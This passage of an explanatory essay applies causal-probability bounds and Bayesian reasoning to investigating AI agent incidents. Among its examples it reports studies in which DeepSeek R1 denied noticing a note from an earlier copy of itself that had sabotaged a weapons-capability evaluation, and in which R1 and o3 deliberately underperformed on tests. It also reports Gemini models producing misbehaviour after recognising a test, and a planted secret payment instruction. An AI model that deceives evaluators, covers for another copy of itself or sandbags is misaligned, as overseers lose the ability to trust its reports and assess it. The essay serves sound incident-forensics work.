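With 100 runs of each kind, the lower bound may be zero, so the tests alone can't show that the line caused an incident. With 2,000, the line more likely than not caused any given incident that followed it. More runs would bring the lower bound closer to its exact value, but the upper bound would stay at 1.

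If the line never prevents an incident, the probability is exactly 1 − 1/RR. Epidemiologists often report this figure as the share of cases due to an exposure. Tian and Pearl point out that this is correct only if the exposure never prevents the disease and nothing else affects both the exposure and the disease.

Courts have often required a risk ratio above 2 before holding a defendant responsible for an injury, because the lower bound on the probability of causation is then above one half. Dawid and colleagues add that a ratio below 2 does not rule out causation. If the incident rates were 6 percent with the line and 4 percent without it, the lower bound would be only 0.33. The line could still have caused every incident that followed it, as long as it prevented every incident that would have happened without it.

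A factor that probably caused past incidents can be a poor predictor of new ones. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding a factor to a case that went well without it would have produced the outcome. For this line, their bounds on that probability are 4 and 6 percent. The owner can therefore blame the line for most of the incidents that follow it and still expect nearly all tasks with the line to go well.

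### When the incident differs from the tests

The bounds assume that the tests resemble the real case. Tian and Pearl use invented figures for a drug to show what can go wrong. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the lower bound on the probability of causation is only 0.125. But the records of patients who chose for themselves show 2 deaths among 1,000 users and 28 among 1,000 non-users.

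The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. The probability of causation is therefore 1.

Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, but AI developers often have both kinds of data. They can run randomised tests of a setting, and they have logs from customers who chose whether to switch it on. If cautious customers avoid the setting, the tests and the logs will give different results, and combining them may give a much better answer than either alone.

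Breaking the results down by type of task can also narrow the range. Suppose half of the owner's test tasks were corrections to old invoices and half were new invoices.

| Type of task | Incidents with the line | Incidents without it | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 10% | 1% | 0.90 |
| New invoices | 2% | 3% | 0 |
| All tasks | 6% | 2% | 0.67 |

If Tuesday's invoice was a correction, the line very probably caused the incident. If it was a new invoice, the tests provide no evidence that the line was the cause. Knowing how a cause works can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of which factors affect which others to tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds.

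### Without what, exactly?

A claim about what would have happened without a particular cause is vague until someone specifies what would have replaced that cause. If Ann hadn't taken her painkiller, for example, she might have taken a different one or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head.

Experiments by Aditya and Gerson show how much this choice can matter. DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note apparently left by an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the copy had swapped in easy questions so that nobody could assess the model for use in weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9 percent of runs.

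When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate fell to 7.4 percent. If these rates are exact, the note's supposed author caused at least 84 percent of the denials. In another experiment, the researchers kept the original note but made R1 rewrite any sentence of its reasoning that referred to who had written it. The rate fell only to 33.0 percent, which by the same calculation gives a lower bound of 30 percent. Both results support the idea that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier copy. But the note's author may have influenced R1 without R1 writing about it, and rewriting sentences would not remove that influence.

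An investigator of an AI system can sometimes rerun the same case, which nobody can do for Ann. If the owner kept the files and messages from Tuesday, the investigator can run the agent on that task 100 times without the line. If five runs lead to an incident, the probability that the line caused the original one is about 0.95. This estimate assumes that the model's random choices in each run are independent of those on Tuesday. Tian and Pearl's bounds instead assume that each case has a fixed, though unknown, response to the factor, which may not be true of a model that picks its words partly at random.

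The probabilities for different causes can add up to more than 1. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, who smoked for 20 years, lived beside a busy, polluted road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and pollution may both have been causes, because removing either one might have prevented the cancer. Tuesday's incident may likewise have required both the prompt line and a confusing email from a customer, so an investigator should not split the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent.

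### Causes nobody listed

These calculations all concern a suspected cause the owner has already thought of. Suppose the owner has two explanations for a series of incidents, the prompt line and a faulty email tool, believes that only one is right, and gives the line a probability of 0.6 and the tool 0.4. The logs then show that nearly all the incidents happened in sessions that had been open for more than an hour. Neither explanation predicts this. The owner estimates that the pattern would appear one time in 10 if the line were responsible and one time in 20 if the tool were.

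By Bayes' rule, the line's probability rises to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. It rises only because the other explanation gave the evidence an even lower probability.

Suppose the owner had kept a probability of 0.2 for unlisted causes and reduced the other two probabilities in proportion, to 0.48 and 0.32. Some unlisted causes would easily explain the pattern, much as one bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that users had left idle for over an hour. If an unlisted cause would produce the pattern four times in ten, the result is very different.

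| Explanation | No room for other causes | 0.2 kept for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt line | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Faulty email tool | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Something else | 0 | 0.56 |

The owner should now look for another cause before changing anything expensive. The weak point is the figure of four times in ten, since nobody can know what an unknown cause would predict. If it were one time in ten, the line would be at 0.57.

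True causes can be hard to imagine in advance. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions a study by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised that a test was looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then deliberately produced it. An investigator who considered only whether the model did not know the action was wrong or hoped to get away with it would have missed this explanation.

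Past investigations can help one judge how much probability to keep back. On AuditBench, an investigator using ordinary chat missed the planted behaviour in nearly two thirds of cases. Someone with a record that poor should keep back far more than 0.2. An engineer who has found the cause of dozens of similar bugs in the same program can keep back less.

### Why things improve after a fix

When a bad week prompts a fix, a drop in incidents afterwards is weak evidence that the fix addressed the right cause, though people often conclude that it did. Suppose a company's agents cause four incidents a week on average, and the company starts a review only after a week with eight or more. If incidents are independent and the underlying rate never changes, such a week occurs about once in 20 weeks. The following week has a 95 percent chance of fewer than eight incidents and a 63 percent chance of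 four or fewer, even if the review achieves nothing.

This is regression to the mean. The week that triggered the review was unusually unlucky, and the next one probably won't be. The same effect can make a tester's edit to a scenario seem to have stopped the misbehaviour.

The improvement is only weak evidence that the fix worked, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose the company thinks its fix has a 50 percent chance of halving the rate and a 50 percent chance of doing nothing.

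| What happens after the fix | Probability that the fix works |
|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 0.50 |
| Fewer than eight incidents in the next week | 0.51 |
| Four or fewer in the next week | 0.60 |
| Eight in total over the next four weeks | 0.92 |

The company can learn more by comparing the later weeks with its long-run average than with the week that caused alarm. It could also give the fix to a random half of its customers at first. A return to normal luck would help both halves equally, so any lasting difference between them would come from the fix.

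A successful fix can also look like a failure. Anthropic repaired the deletion bug in Claude Code six days before releasing an unrelated harmful instruction, so a user comparing the weeks before and after the repair might have concluded that the fix hadn't worked.

### Rules for changing one's mind

Investigators are less likely to explain away an awkward result if they write down their predictions before the experiment. In a poker example from *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), an agent built on a Claude Haiku model wrote out its estimate of its chances and the rule it was supposed to follow. In one hand, its figures meant it should raise, but it overrode the rule because it judged the hand to be of "marginal strength".

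Nearly all of these errors went the same way, whereas an agent that was just bad at comparing numbers should have erred about equally in both directions. The researchers suspected that the agent was hedging. If so, there should be fewer overrides when the prompt tells the agent to apply the rule mechanically. A useful written prediction would also include the size of the expected drop and the results that would count against the explanation.

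Removing the suspected cause and then restoring it also helps. If the owner deletes the prompt line and incidents fall from 6 to 2 percent, something else that changed on the same day may be responsible. If the rate returns to 6 percent when the line is restored, a coincidence would have had to happen twice. The owner should do this with simulated customers, because restoring the line in real use would expose people to mistakes the owner expects. Testing both versions at the same time on randomly assigned tasks works just as well, since any outside change would affect both.

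Confidence in a causal explanation should fall when the model or its harness changes. In the poker study, misapplying the rule accounted for 33.4 percent of the Haiku agent's errors that the researchers could interpret. When they repeated the test with DeepSeek-Reasoner, the figure was 8.4 percent (95 percent interval, 6.2 to 11.2), and about half of the errors came from bad estimates. An engineer who relied on the Haiku explanation to fix DeepSeek-Reasoner would have missed the main cause of its errors.

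A rough calculation can show how far to lower confidence. Suppose the owner is 90 percent sure that the prompt line causes most incidents, and then the developer replaces the model. If the old finding has a 60 percent chance of still applying, and the owner would otherwise be 30 percent sure that the line causes most incidents, the owner's confidence falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Repeating the original test on the new model could raise it again.

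Investigators should also check whether their past confidence was justified. Suppose a team was 90 percent sure of each of 20 explanations, and 13 of them passed later tests. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The team's score is (13 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9²) ÷ 20 = 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50 percent every time.

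An explanation can pass later tests and still be wrong, so practice cases with known answers are valuable. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* tries one such case, in which two versions of a model send $500 to the wrong person. One version has a secret instruction to do so, and the other makes an honest mistake because the researchers changed one letter of the payee's address wherever it appears. A good forensic report should blame only the version with the secret instruction.

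### A correction about o3

Aditya and Gerson had to revise one of their conclusions. Clarifying the warning about high arithmetic scores had nearly ended DeepSeek R1's deliberate underperformance, and it also cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6 percent of runs to zero. They wrote that unclear instructions "fully explained" the behaviour of both models.

A researcher who had studied o3 in a similar test objected that o3 had not underperformed there when a high score had some unrelated consequence, such as losing points or an update to a spreadsheet. If o3 had simply mistaken the warning for a request to do badly, it should have made the same mistake in those cases. Aditya and Gerson's side replied that the prompt also said the test would help decide whether to deploy the model. Only a warning about deployment conflicted with that statement, so the conflict might have caused the confusion.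 They wanted to see the same comparison without the statement.

The other researcher already had data from a minimal prompt that left the sentence out. With that prompt, o3's accuracy was still 10.6 percentage points lower under the original warning, and it did not drop significantly for the unrelated consequences. Aditya and Gerson's side agreed that this answered the objection. They had already withdrawn their claim to a full explanation, saying that confusion was consistent with o3's behaviour in their own test but that the evidence was far from conclusive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which came later, gives misunderstanding as the explanation for R1 only.

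The original claim was overconfident for reasons that were visible at the time. Aditya and Gerson had designed the clarifications for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, and they could not read o3's full reasoning. They also hadn't dealt with the earlier experiments on o3. Their best decision was to say in advance which result would change their minds.

The explanation for R1 is stronger but not certain. When the researchers added only a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of R1's maximum ability, it still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. In many of those runs, R1 acknowledged the sentence but found reasons to underperform anyway, in one case on the grounds that it had to avoid a high score "to be deployed". Aditya and Gerson treat this as a clarification that did not get through to R1, but R1 could also have been trying to be deployed.

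The two sides still disagree about what clarifications prove. The critic expects some combination of edits to make almost any misbehaviour disappear, and so considers its disappearance poor evidence of innocence. Aditya and Gerson's side answers that its edits addressed only the misunderstanding, and that it had not tried dozens of edits on o3 until one worked.

### Do such numbers give false precision?

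Many people would distrust a figure such as 0.33 in an incident report. The 0.2 set aside for unlisted causes was a guess, and so was the chance that an unknown cause would produce the pattern in the logs. Bayes' rule turns these guesses into a result with two decimal places, which a manager may mistake for a measurement. An investigator who wants a particular verdict could also choose guesses that produce it.

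The objection is right about the decimal places, but leaving out the numbers does not remove the guesses. An investigator who writes that the line "probably" caused the incidents has also judged the other possible causes, but readers cannot see that judgment. Numbers make it easier to dispute, and they can be scored later.

The dispute about o3 might have been shorter if each side had given a rough estimate of how much of o3's underperformance was an attempt to avoid the consequences. The critic claimed only that some of it was, however small the share. Aditya and Gerson's side asked whether there was strong evidence that this drove the behaviour. Both positions could be correct, and the estimates would have made that clear.

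Giving a range is usually more honest than giving a single figure, provided the investigator explains what the range depends on. In the example of the long sessions, the owner could report a chance between one in three and three in five that the line is the cause, depending mainly on how well an unknown cause would explain the pattern. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the investigator should report that the tests cannot settle the question.

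A rough range of probability is often enough to act on. Deleting one line from a prompt takes almost no effort, so the owner could reasonably do it if there is a one-in-three chance that the line is a cause, and keep looking for others. Retraining the agent is expensive and could introduce new faults, so its developer should want much stronger evidence first.
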